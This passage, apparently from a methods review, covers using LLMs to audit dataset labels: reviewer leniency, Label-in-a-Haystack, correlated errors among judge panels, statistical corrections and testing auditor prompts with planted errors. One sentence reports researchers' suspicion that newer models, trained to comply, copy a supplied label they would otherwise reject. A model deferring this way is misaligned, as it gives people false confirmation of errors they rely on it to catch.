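In the better pipeline, the LLM kept a formula if it answered "yes" and supplied a correction if it answered "no" or "?". People would then review the "?" cases first, then the "no" cases, then the "yes" cases. The researchers simulated a reviewer who fixes every error they see, and calculated how much of each dataset they would have to review before 90% of the formulas were right. The figures are for Gemma 4 31B, the best of three models.

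| Procedure | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Review the original formulas in random order | 76% | 76% |
| Let the LLM write new formulas, then review them in random order | 61% | 29% |
| Let the LLM check and correct the originals, then review by verdict | 20% | 5% |

Gemma showed little sign of over-approval. It answered "yes" to about half of the formulas, and more than 97% of those were right. In FOLIO, that means it approved about four of the 117 wrong formulas, counting "?" as a refusal to approve. It answered "no" to about 3% of the correct ones. Syntax errors in 29 of the 117 made the task easier, but most of the others had the wrong meaning.

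A formula gives a reviewer more to check than a one-word label does, because the model can compare its parts with the sentence one by one. A rejection also has to include a corrected formula. The option to answer "?" may have helped too, because a model in doubt didn't have to approve or reject the formula. Brunello and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

The comparison also leaves out the main advantage of working blind, which is that a disagreement between the old and new formulas can serve as a warning. The pipeline that discarded the old formula never compared the two. Software can test whether two formulas are logically equivalent, so a version of the pipeline that flagged every mismatch might have done better.

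### Label-in-a-Haystack

Some items have more than one reasonable label, so a different answer isn't necessarily an error. The tweet "But guess what? I'm sober" could count as joy, optimism or surprise, but blind relabelling would treat any difference between these as a disagreement. Chochlakis and colleagues wanted to flag only labels that nobody could reasonably defend. Their method, Label-in-a-Haystack (described earlier), puts the item and its existing label among the examples in the prompt and has the model label the item again. The model could simply copy the existing label, so a different answer serves as a warning about that label and as a proposed replacement.

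The method makes use of the model's bias towards the existing label. If the label is at all plausible to the model, including it in the examples is usually enough to make the model repeat it. The model rejects only labels that are very implausible to it, so the method in effect sets a high threshold for rejection without any instruction about strictness.

Chochlakis and colleagues asked people whether the existing emotion labels were reasonable, both when the model had copied them and when it hadn't. They also tested asking the model directly whether a label was reasonable.

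| Model and method | Kept labels that people found reasonable | Flagged labels that people found unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Label-in-a-Haystack | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini, Label-in-a-Haystack | 42 of 60 | 27 of 39 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct question | 34 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Llama 3 70B, Label-in-a-Haystack | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Failure to copy a label was a strong sign of a problem with that label for GPT-4 but a weak one for Llama 3 70B. With GPT-4o mini, the direct question produced more false flags than Label-in-a-Haystack but was slightly more accurate on the labels it kept. On a second emotion dataset, people judged 17 of the 23 labels that Label-in-a-Haystack flagged to be unreasonable, compared with 19 of the 40 that the direct question flagged.

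People also preferred GPT-4's replacement to the existing label in 41 of 56 cases. When GPT-4 labelled tweets in the ordinary way, without the existing label among its examples, people preferred its answer in only 28 of 60. GPT-4's disagreement with a label therefore seems more informative, at least for emotions, when it has seen that label.

The benefit for training was slight. A small model's F1 score rose from 0.689 to 0.692 when the researchers replaced flagged labels in both the training and test data. When they replaced them only in the training data, the score fell to 0.680. Part of the rise may therefore come from test labels that matched the model's output more closely.

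The human judges were six male student researchers aged 20 to 28, a narrow group to decide which emotions or moral judgements are reasonable. The models also rejected majority-vote labels more often than individual annotators' labels, so a flag may reflect how the dataset combines opinions. On moral judgements, some models copied random labels as readily as real ones. The method worked well on a factual task, sorting questions by answer type, but the errors there were random labels, which are easier to spot than plausible mistakes.

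Newer models won't necessarily make the method work better. GPT-4 did better than the later GPT-4o mini, and Chochlakis and colleagues suspect that training newer models to comply with the user makes them more willing to copy a label they would otherwise reject.

### Choosing what the reviewer sees

The procedures differ in when the existing label reaches the reviewer and in what the reviewer has to produce.

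| Procedure | What the reviewer sees | When it sees the earlier verdict | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial auditor prompt | Item and label | From the start | A case against the label and a verdict |
| Separate claim check | Item and a list of claims | Before its verdict on the item | A quotation for each claim |
| Commit first | Item alone, then the earlier verdict | After its own first answer | A confirmed reason for any change |
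| Blind relabelling | Item alone | Never | A label, ideally with a probability |
| Blind description | Item alone | Never; a classifier makes the comparison | A description |
| Check and correct | Item and label | From the start | A corrected label if it doesn't approve |
| Label-in-a-Haystack | Item and label among other examples | From the start, as an example | A label |
| Source check | Question, competing answers and references | After other models have disagreed with it | A source that settles the question |

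For a film review labelled POS, blind relabelling is the natural first step because the task is easy, the model's mistakes are unlikely to match the annotator's, and one call per item is enough. The team can then make a second call only for items where the two labels differ, asking the model which words in the review decide between them without saying where each label came from.

Checking claims separately takes more preparation for POS, because the label is a single claim. The team would first have to write down what the label implies, for example that the writer's final judgement is favourable, and then have the model confirm or refute it with a quotation. The method is better suited to labels with several conditions, such as a breach of a policy with four requirements. But Liu and Gao's results come from code, and nobody seems to have tested the separate check on category labels.

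For emotions and other subjective categories, Label-in-a-Haystack or a high confidence threshold would help avoid flagging reasonable differences of opinion. For specialised facts, such as the severity of a software flaw, the cybersecurity audit suggests checking a source before changing a label, even when a majority of strong models disagree with the label.

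## How can the verdicts of biased reviewers be combined and corrected?

A team can combine the verdicts of several reviewers, or measure how often one reviewer errs and correct its totals, instead of changing what a reviewer sees. Combining verdicts can change the decision on each label, while correcting the totals only improves the estimate of how many labels are wrong.

### Why a majority misses what its members miss

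The case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If all voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Lenient reviewers don't meet the first condition when the label is wrong. Suppose three independent reviewers each detect 25% of wrong labels and reject 4% of correct ones. At least two of them will flag a wrong label only 16% of the time and a correct one 0.5% of the time, so the majority is more lenient than each reviewer alone.

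LLMs don't make their mistakes independently either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models saw no existing labels, and their answers were scored against the majority of 100 human annotators. On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second dataset, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best single model 84.2%.

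If the nine models had made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time on MNLI. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where we would expect fewer than one with independent mistakes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured a ρ of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models like these could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Methods that give better models more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy that independent models would reach.

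Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels choose the better of two responses. The table shows results on the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
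| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. Mixing strong and weak models did more, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strong models. The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, so it doesn't predict which panel will be right most often.

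### Letting four judges overrule ten

If judges rarely reject anything, a few rejections can be more informative than the majority's approval. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a "minority veto" on the code feedback, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid.

They compared voting rules by how far each rule's estimate of the share of valid feedback was from the true share. The maximum error is the largest such difference across the six models whose feedback people had labelled.

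| Rule | Maximum error after data repair | Error-detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| Veto by four judges | 2.8% | 30.9% |

The repair dealt with verdicts that were missing because a judge had misquoted the feedback or used the wrong format. Before the repair, 9.7% of verdicts were missing, and the majority rule had a maximum error of 14.8%, slightly worse than the 13.5% from approving everything. The veto was much less sensitive to missing verdicts because it counts only rejections.

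The veto rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback, which gives it a J of 0.26, compared with 0.21 for a typical single judge. This is a modest gain for 14 times as many calls. If 14 judges with typical rates made their mistakes independently, a veto by four would catch 48% of invalid items and reject only 0.2% of valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught more errors than the veto but also rejected far more valid feedback.

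Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so a team with different judges or a different task would need its own labelled sample to set the threshold. On the unrepaired data, the veto's maximum error on held-out models was 4.4%.

### Correcting one reviewer's total

A team that knows a reviewer's error rates can work backwards from the share of labels it approves. Let g be the share of labels that are correct, f the false-rejection rate and d the error-detection rate. The reviewer approves a share 1 − f of the correct labels and a share 1 − d of the wrong ones, so the total share approved is

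P = g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − d)

Solving for g gives

g = (P − 1 + d) / (d − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges.

In the earlier example, the reviewer approved 943 of 1,000 labels, with f = 0.04 and d = 0.25. The formula gives (0.943 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.92, which is the true share of correct labels.

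The denominator, d − f, is J, and a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. If the reviewer had approved 953 labels, the estimated share of wrong labels would have been 3% instead of 8%, and with 933 approvals it would have been 13%. A difference of ten approvals can easily arise by chance. For a reviewer with a J of 0.80, the same difference would change the estimate by only 1.25 percentage points.

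The team also has to estimate f and d from labels that people have checked, which adds more uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the estimate, rewritten here in terms of f and d:

variance = [P(1 − P)/n + g²f(1 − f)/m₁ + (1 − g)²d(1 − d)/m₀] / (d − f)²

Suppose the reviewer checks n = 1,000 labels sampled from a much larger dataset, and people check another 200 at random, finding m₁ = 184 correct and m₀ = 16 wrong. If the team uses those 200 only to measure the reviewer's error rates, its corrected estimate of the share of wrong labels has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The human checks alone give an estimate of 8%, with a margin of about 4 points. With such a weak reviewer, the team would do better to ignore the reviewer's verdicts.

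### The correction counts errors without finding them

Even a perfect estimate of g doesn't correct any individual verdict. In the example, the team would learn that about 80 labels are wrong, but not which 60 of the 943 approvals were mistakes. The estimate can still help a team decide whether a dataset needs relabelling, or compare two annotators.

It also has little data to use when the reviewer flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor LLM agents handling transactions, describes a case in which the judge reported no defects. When a lenient reviewer flags nothing, that is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. For example, a reviewer that detects 20% of errors and never rejects a correct label would flag none of 50 labels about 5% of the time even if 29% of them were wrong.

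### Estimating many judges at once

Jain and colleagues extended the correction to all 14 judges and all 14 models that wrote feedback. For each pair, they wrote down the same equation as for a single reviewer:

P_ij = g_i(1 − f_j) + (1 − g_i)(1 − d_j)

P_ij is the share of model i's feedback that judge j approved. Pairing 14 models with 14 judges gives 196 observed shares. A regression uses these to estimate 42 unknowns: one g for each model, and an f and a d for each judge.

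The observed approval shares alone can't show whether the models made few errors and the judges were good, or the models made many errors and the judges were poor. If every model made half as many errors and every judge had twice the J and the same false-rejection rate, the shares would be exactly the same. Without human labels, the regression's maximum error was 15.8%.

Human labels remove the ambiguity. Jain and colleagues calculated some true values of g and the judges' actual rates from the models with fully labelled feedback. They then fitted the regression to both the approval shares and these known values, giving the most weight to the error-detection rates. With one labelled model, the regression did about as well as the best veto. With five, its maximum error on the remaining model was 1.2%.

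That comparison slightly favours the regression, because its 1.2% is an average over six tests, each leaving out one model, whereas the veto's 2.8% is its largest error across six models. Still, with four or five labelled models, the regression's error was lower than the best voting rule's even with the worst choice of calibration data.

Feedback from five models amounts to roughly 5,000 human-labelled items. Labelling that many makes sense if a team will assess many more models with the same judges. In a label audit, annotators or labelling models would replace the models that wrote feedback, and the team would need to have checked every label from at least one of these annotators or labelling models.

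### Do the error rates stay the same?

The regression assumes that each judge has the same f and d regardless of which model wrote the feedback. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and their figures suggest it holds only roughly. If the veto had caught 30.9% of invalid feedback and rejected 4.5% of valid feedback for every model, it would have overstated the share of GPT-4's feedback that was valid by 5.4 points, about twice the veto's largest actual error.

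Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges marked answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to mathematics and biology exam questions. The table shows each judge's J.

| Subject and judge | Gemma's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
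| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts on both models with the same error rates increased this false gap to 33 points.

Rates can also change because the mix of items changes, even if the reviewer treats each kind of item as before. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the correction becomes biased when the reviewer handles the kinds of item that become more common unusually well or badly. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. If half of the errors in the calibration sample are obvious, the reviewer's measured detection rate will be 45%. If only a fifth of the errors in the real dataset are obvious, the true rate is 24%. With a false-rejection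 rate of 4%, the formula would give an estimate of about 4% wrong labels when the true figure is 8%.

A newer estimator, PPI++, avoids carrying rates over from one source to another. It starts with the share of correct labels in a human-checked sample from the dataset itself and adjusts it:

estimate = share correct in the sample + λ × (share approved in the dataset − share approved in the sample)

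The weight λ shrinks towards zero as J falls, so a poor reviewer has little influence and the estimate relies on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead (14.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge). PPI++ seems the safer choice for a single dataset from which a team can draw a random sample for people to check. The older formula can handle a calibration sample with a different share of errors, but only if f and d stay the same.

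### When does a model reviewer save human labels?

Human labels spent on measuring a reviewer could instead measure the dataset directly. Choi and colleagues worked out which use is more efficient. Their ratio η is the number of human labels needed for a simple random check, divided by the number needed to calibrate the reviewer for the same precision:

η = g(1 − g)(d − f)² / [g√(f(1 − f)) + (1 − g)√(d(1 − d))]²

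The reviewer saves labels only if η is above 1. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical reviewers.

| Error-detection rate | False-rejection rate | η if 8% of labels are wrong | η if 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 5% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 1% | 4.4 | 5.0 |

When 8% of labels are wrong, calibrating the lenient reviewer in the first row takes about 14 times as many human labels as a random check. A low false-rejection rate matters most when errors are rare, because nearly all the labels are then correct and even a small uncertainty in f affects the total.

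These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that the team can choose how many correct and wrong labels to calibrate on, and that the model can review unlimited labels for free. At an 8% error rate, people would have to check 12 or 13 labels on average to find each wrong one.

Of the 56 pairs of answering and checking models tested on text questions, only six had an η above 1. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 checking the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 checking GPT-5.5 reached only 0.25, although 84% of Claude's verdicts were right. No pair had an η above 1 on questions with images. When Choi and colleagues included the price of the model calls, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

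*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges beat human checking alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did beat it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

Choi and colleagues also describe a way to use a model without trusting its verdicts. They sort items into groups by the model's stated confidence, have people check a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. This works even if the confidence figures are inaccurate. With 200 human labels allocated in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many of the labels then went to small groups.

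### Finding out which verdicts to trust

To fix individual labels, a team needs to know which verdicts are unreliable. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for estimating the probability that a person would agree with each of a judge's choices between two responses. The method trains a small model to predict agreement, starting with a few choices that people have checked. It then adjusts each estimate using similar cases, sends uncertain cases to people and repeats the process with their answers. Because the method relies on similarity to checked cases, it could still overestimate agreement for a kind of mistake that no one has checked.

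Another approach is to compare reviewers' reasons instead of counting their votes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built an auditor for groups of LLM agents that had each solved the same problem:

1. The system splits each written solution into steps and merges similar steps, forming a tree that branches where the solutions diverge.
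2. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch.
3. The auditor follows the branch with the better evidence until it reaches an answer.

The prompt instructs the auditor to judge "PROCESS QUALITY, not popularity", but it also states how many agents support each branch. Yang and colleagues worried that the auditor would still favour the popular branch, so they trained it on forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. The correct branch had more supporters in some examples and fewer in others, so the auditor couldn't learn to rely on either popularity or unpopularity. This training, which they call anti-consensus preference optimization, made the auditor more likely to choose the correct branch.

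On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the trained auditor chose the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary LLM judge. Where the majority was right, the auditor kept the right answer 97% of the time and the judge 90%, so the auditor wasn't simply contradicting the majority more often.

A test on two sets of factual questions separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of the training. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. Each result uses the same three agents' solutions.

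| Method | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| LLM judge comparing whole solutions | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| Auditor with the prompt only | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| Trained auditor | 34.2% | 63.4% |

Comparing solutions where they diverge helped even without training, and training added about two more points. The study didn't test the simpler remedy of leaving the number of supporters out of the prompt. Its models were small, with three to eight billion parameters, and the auditor's advantage over voting on the mathematics problems fell below one point with the strongest model.

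The auditor can only choose among answers the agents have already given, so it can't correct an error when all of them are wrong. None of the three agents had the right answer in 83% of the majority's errors on MuSiQue and 76% of those on TriviaQA. Similarly, choosing among the verdicts of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges can't catch the invalid feedback that all of them missed.

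## How can an auditor prompt be tested before its verdicts are used?

The same auditor prompt can help one model a great deal and another hardly at all. The 978-line review prompt that Zubeldia and colleagues tested raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection of planted errors in astrophysics papers by 25 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by less than one. A team therefore has to test a prompt with its own model and its own labels:

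1. Draw a random sample from the dataset and have at least two people label it without seeing the existing labels.
2. Take items whose labels these people confirmed, and make a second copy of each with a wrong label.
3. Divide the items into a development set and a test set, keeping both copies of an item in the same set.
4. Run a neutral prompt and the candidate auditor prompts on the development set, with one label per request, and choose one auditor prompt.
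5. Run the neutral prompt and the chosen prompt once on the test set, and report the error-detection rate and the false-rejection rate of each.
6. Use the error rate in the random sample to work out how many flags people would have to check, and whether that is worth the cost.

Using one label per request matters because half the labels in the planted set are wrong. If a request contained many of these labels, the high error rate could make the model stricter than it would be on the real dataset.

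### Labelling the sample blind

People tend to agree with labels they have seen, so those who provide the reference labels should not see the existing ones. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own abilities, describes an audit of 420 automatic labels. The auditor worked from a file that hid the automated scores and reviewed the 42 disagreements in a separate pass. Wang attributes 40 of them to failures in extracting an answer from a model's response and counts only one as a labelling error, which gives an error rate of 0.24%.

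That low figure depends on the second pass and on leaving out extraction failures, which can also make a label wrong. A team should save the blind labels and decide what counts as an error before it reconciles any disagreements.

In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 1,220 records of how developers changed instruction packages for AI agents. Two researchers separately reviewed the model's labels and reasons for a random sample of 293 records, then agreed on a final version. They kept 95.9% of the model's labels, but Wu and colleagues call this figure an upper bound because the human consensus started from the model's output.

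The model had assigned 83.9% of the labels in the final version. This figure may be too high as well, since someone reading a plausible list of labels can easily overlook a missing one. The researchers also checked every record with a low-confidence label and removed 31 of those 38 labels. They based the accuracy figures on the random sample alone, because including records chosen for being doubtful would have distorted the results.

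Blind labelling still leaves some items unsettled. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged whether search results supported factual claims, without seeing an automatic verifier's verdicts. The annotators agreed on 78% of the claims. Among those, the verifier was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A team could ask a third person to settle disagreements between annotators. Dropping the disputed items would probably make the test easier than the real task.

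Amatya and colleagues sampled similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims. Such a sample shows how far to trust each kind of verdict, but its overall agreement doesn't apply to the full set of claims.

### Why a random sample is too small

Suppose a team labels 200 random items from a dataset in which 8% of the labels are wrong. It can expect 16 wrong labels and 184 correct ones. If the neutral prompt catches 4 of the 16, its measured detection rate is 25%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n items:

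(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If the prompt catches 4 of the 16 wrong labels, the interval for its catch rate runs from about 10% to 49%. The sample gives a much more precise estimate of false rejection. If the prompt flags 7 of the 184 correct labels, the interval is about 2% to 8%.

Sixteen errors are also too few to compare two prompts. Suppose the auditor prompt catches three errors that the neutral prompt misses, but misses one that the neutral prompt catches. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 62.5% of the time. With 100 wrong labels, the auditor prompt might catch 20 that the neutral prompt misses and miss 5 that it catches. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. These percentages come from McNemar's exact test, which uses only the items on which the prompts differ,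 so both prompts have to check the same items.

Measuring a detection rate of about 25% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 72 wrong labels. A random sample would need about 900 items to contain that many if 8% of the labels are wrong, and 7,200 if 1% are. Checking the same 16 errors ten times isn't a substitute for finding more errors, because the results for one error tend to be similar. Alharbi had models review the same planted errors repeatedly and grouped the results by error in the statistical analysis.

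### Planting wrong labels

A tester can plant as many wrong labels as the test needs. They can show the model a film review that people have confirmed as positive, labelled POS in one request and NEG in another. The text is the same, so a difference in how often the model flags the two copies comes from the label. The set also needs negative reviews labelled POS, to cover errors in both directions.

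Planted errors can also vary in difficulty. Zubeldia and colleagues graded theirs as subtle, clear or blatant, and the strongest review systems caught 57–73% of the subtle ones. A team testing a label auditor could separate near misses, such as "joy" for "optimism", from obvious mistakes, such as "joy" for "anger".

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test similar to label checking. The researchers put deliberate errors into a table of information that people had extracted from documents, then asked an LLM to review it. The LLM caught one of ten wrong publication dates and approved all seven wrong entries for a document's objective. It also missed 40 cells that were wrong because of swapped columns or rows, and cited page numbers to support them. So a reference attached to an approval is weak evidence that the model has checked anything.

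### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Planted errors can make a reviewer look far better than it is. On the compliance messages, GPT-4.1 rejected most of the planted wrong labels, which were chosen at random, but repeated most of the older model's real mistakes, partly because those mistakes were on harder messages.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues found a similar gap in reviews of scientific papers (*Beyond Imitation*, 2026). Their best system caught more than 70% of the most serious contradictions they had planted in machine-learning papers. In papers that researchers had withdrawn because of real errors, it found only 16–26% of those errors, depending on how closely the review had to match the stated reason for withdrawal. The withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, so the type of error can't explain the whole difference. Planted errors may also be easier to spot because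 they fit their surroundings badly. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions didn't follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences.

How hard planted errors are to find also depends on which model plants them. In *FLAWS* (2025), models had more trouble finding errors planted by GPT-5 than by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that its first planted errors were so basic that models found them at once. Making harder ones meant deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The equivalent for an item with several labels is to remove one.

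Some planted errors are not errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inspected 40 of its own and judged 33 to be valid errors, five ambiguous and two not wrong. Swapped labels need the same check, particularly for subjective categories, where the new label may be as reasonable as the old one.

Planted errors are probably best modeled on real ones. The wrong labels in the random sample show which categories annotators confuse, and the team can plant the same confusions in similar proportions. It should still report the results for real and planted errors separately. If the auditor prompt beats the neutral one on planted errors but not on real ones, the team has reason to distrust the gain, although a small number of real errors is not conclusive evidence.

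### Checking what the auditor approved

Real errors can also be found among the labels that the auditor didn't flag. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) used unflagged labels as a control when they audited human ratings of how helpful responses were. Their filter flagged top-rated responses that, when shown to a model as examples, made it worse at predicting similar top-rated responses. They paired each flagged response with a similar low-rated one and had Gemini 3.1 Pro decide whether the two had the same flaw despite their different ratings. It found this contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged pairs (25.7%) and in 4 of 70 randomly chosen unflagged pairs (5.7%).

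Without the control group, the 25.7% might have come from an arbitrator that labels about a quarter of all pairs contradictory. The comparison rules that out. It also shows that a filter can flag pairs with a high error rate and still miss most errors. If 5.7% of the roughly 2,540 unflagged pairs were contradictory, the filter caught 18 contradictions and missed about 145, a detection rate of 11%. The control group was small, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%.

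These rates also depend on Gemini's judgement, because Song and colleagues collected no new human labels. In a related audit of preference data, three models from different companies all agreed on only 48% of pairs, and differed mainly in strictness. To test an auditor prompt, people should check flagged and unflagged labels mixed together, without knowing which are which.

### Choosing the prompt on one set and testing it on another

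A team that tries several prompts and keeps the best one will usually overestimate its detection rate. Suppose five prompts all have a true detection rate of 25%, and their results on 100 wrong labels vary independently. The best of the five will appear to catch about 30%. This probably happened with Liu and Gao's reframing prompt, whose gain shrank on new functions.

The best prompt can also differ between kinds of data. Zubeldia and colleagues tried a shorter version of their long prompt with GPT-5.5. The shorter version found more errors than the long one in astrophysics papers (69% against 61%) but fewer in machine-learning papers (76% against 81%). Chance may explain part of this reversal, since the long prompt's rates have margins of error of five to seven points. Either way, a team that tested the prompts in only one field would have had little basis for predicting which was better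 in the other.

A test set is useful only if nobody has adjusted the prompt to it. Zubeldia and colleagues froze their review system the day before the astrophysics papers appeared. The papers were also newer than the training data of every model in the study. With an older public dataset, a model may remember the original labels and catch a planted change without reading the item carefully. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) tuned each method on a small part of the data and evaluated it on the remaining 90%. A team that changes its prompt after seeing the test results needs new test items.

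### When is a flag worth a human look?

Checking a flag costs the same whether or not the label is wrong, but only a wrong label repays the cost. If a look costs c and a corrected label is worth v, the expected gain from a flag is

flag precision × v − c

so a look pays when flag precision is above c/v. If a look costs $0.50 and a corrected label is worth $5, more than 10% of the flags have to be right.

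The planted set can't supply this precision directly, because half of its labels are wrong. The team has to combine the detection rate d and false-rejection rate f with the dataset's error rate e:

flag precision = d × e / (d × e + f × (1 − e))

The table applies these values to the four invented reviewers from the earlier comparison of skeptical prompts. Each reviewer checks 1,000 labels, 80 of which are wrong.

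| Reviewer | Flags | Errors found | Flag precision | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 57 | 20 | 35% | $72 |
| Skeptical, additional flags at random | 407 | 48 | 12% | $37 |
| Skeptical, lower threshold only | 237 | 48 | 20% | $122 |
| Skeptical, better discrimination | 140 | 48 | 34% | $170 |

The reviewer with random additional flags meets the 10% requirement overall, but it is worth less than the neutral prompt. Only 8% of the 350 flags it adds are right, too few to justify checking them. The team should therefore apply the 10% requirement to the additional flags as well as to the average. A lower threshold for flagging can be worthwhile even if the reviewer gets no better at telling wrong labels from correct ones, since about 16% of the flags it adds are right.

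If the prompt asks for a probability of error, the team can use the development set to choose the cutoff. The team groups labels by the probability the model gave, works out what share of each group would be wrong at the dataset's error rate, and flags the groups where that share is above 10%. This works even if the model's stated probabilities are too high or too low.

People also make mistakes when they check flags. As *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* points out, relabelling can leave errors in place or add new ones. If people correct a share r of the wrong labels they see and spoil a share s of the correct ones, and a spoiled label costs as much as a corrected one is worth, a look pays only when

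flag precision > (c/v + s) / (r + s)

With r = 90% and s = 2%, the required precision rises from 10% to 13%, and checking every flag from the reviewer that adds flags at random would lose money.
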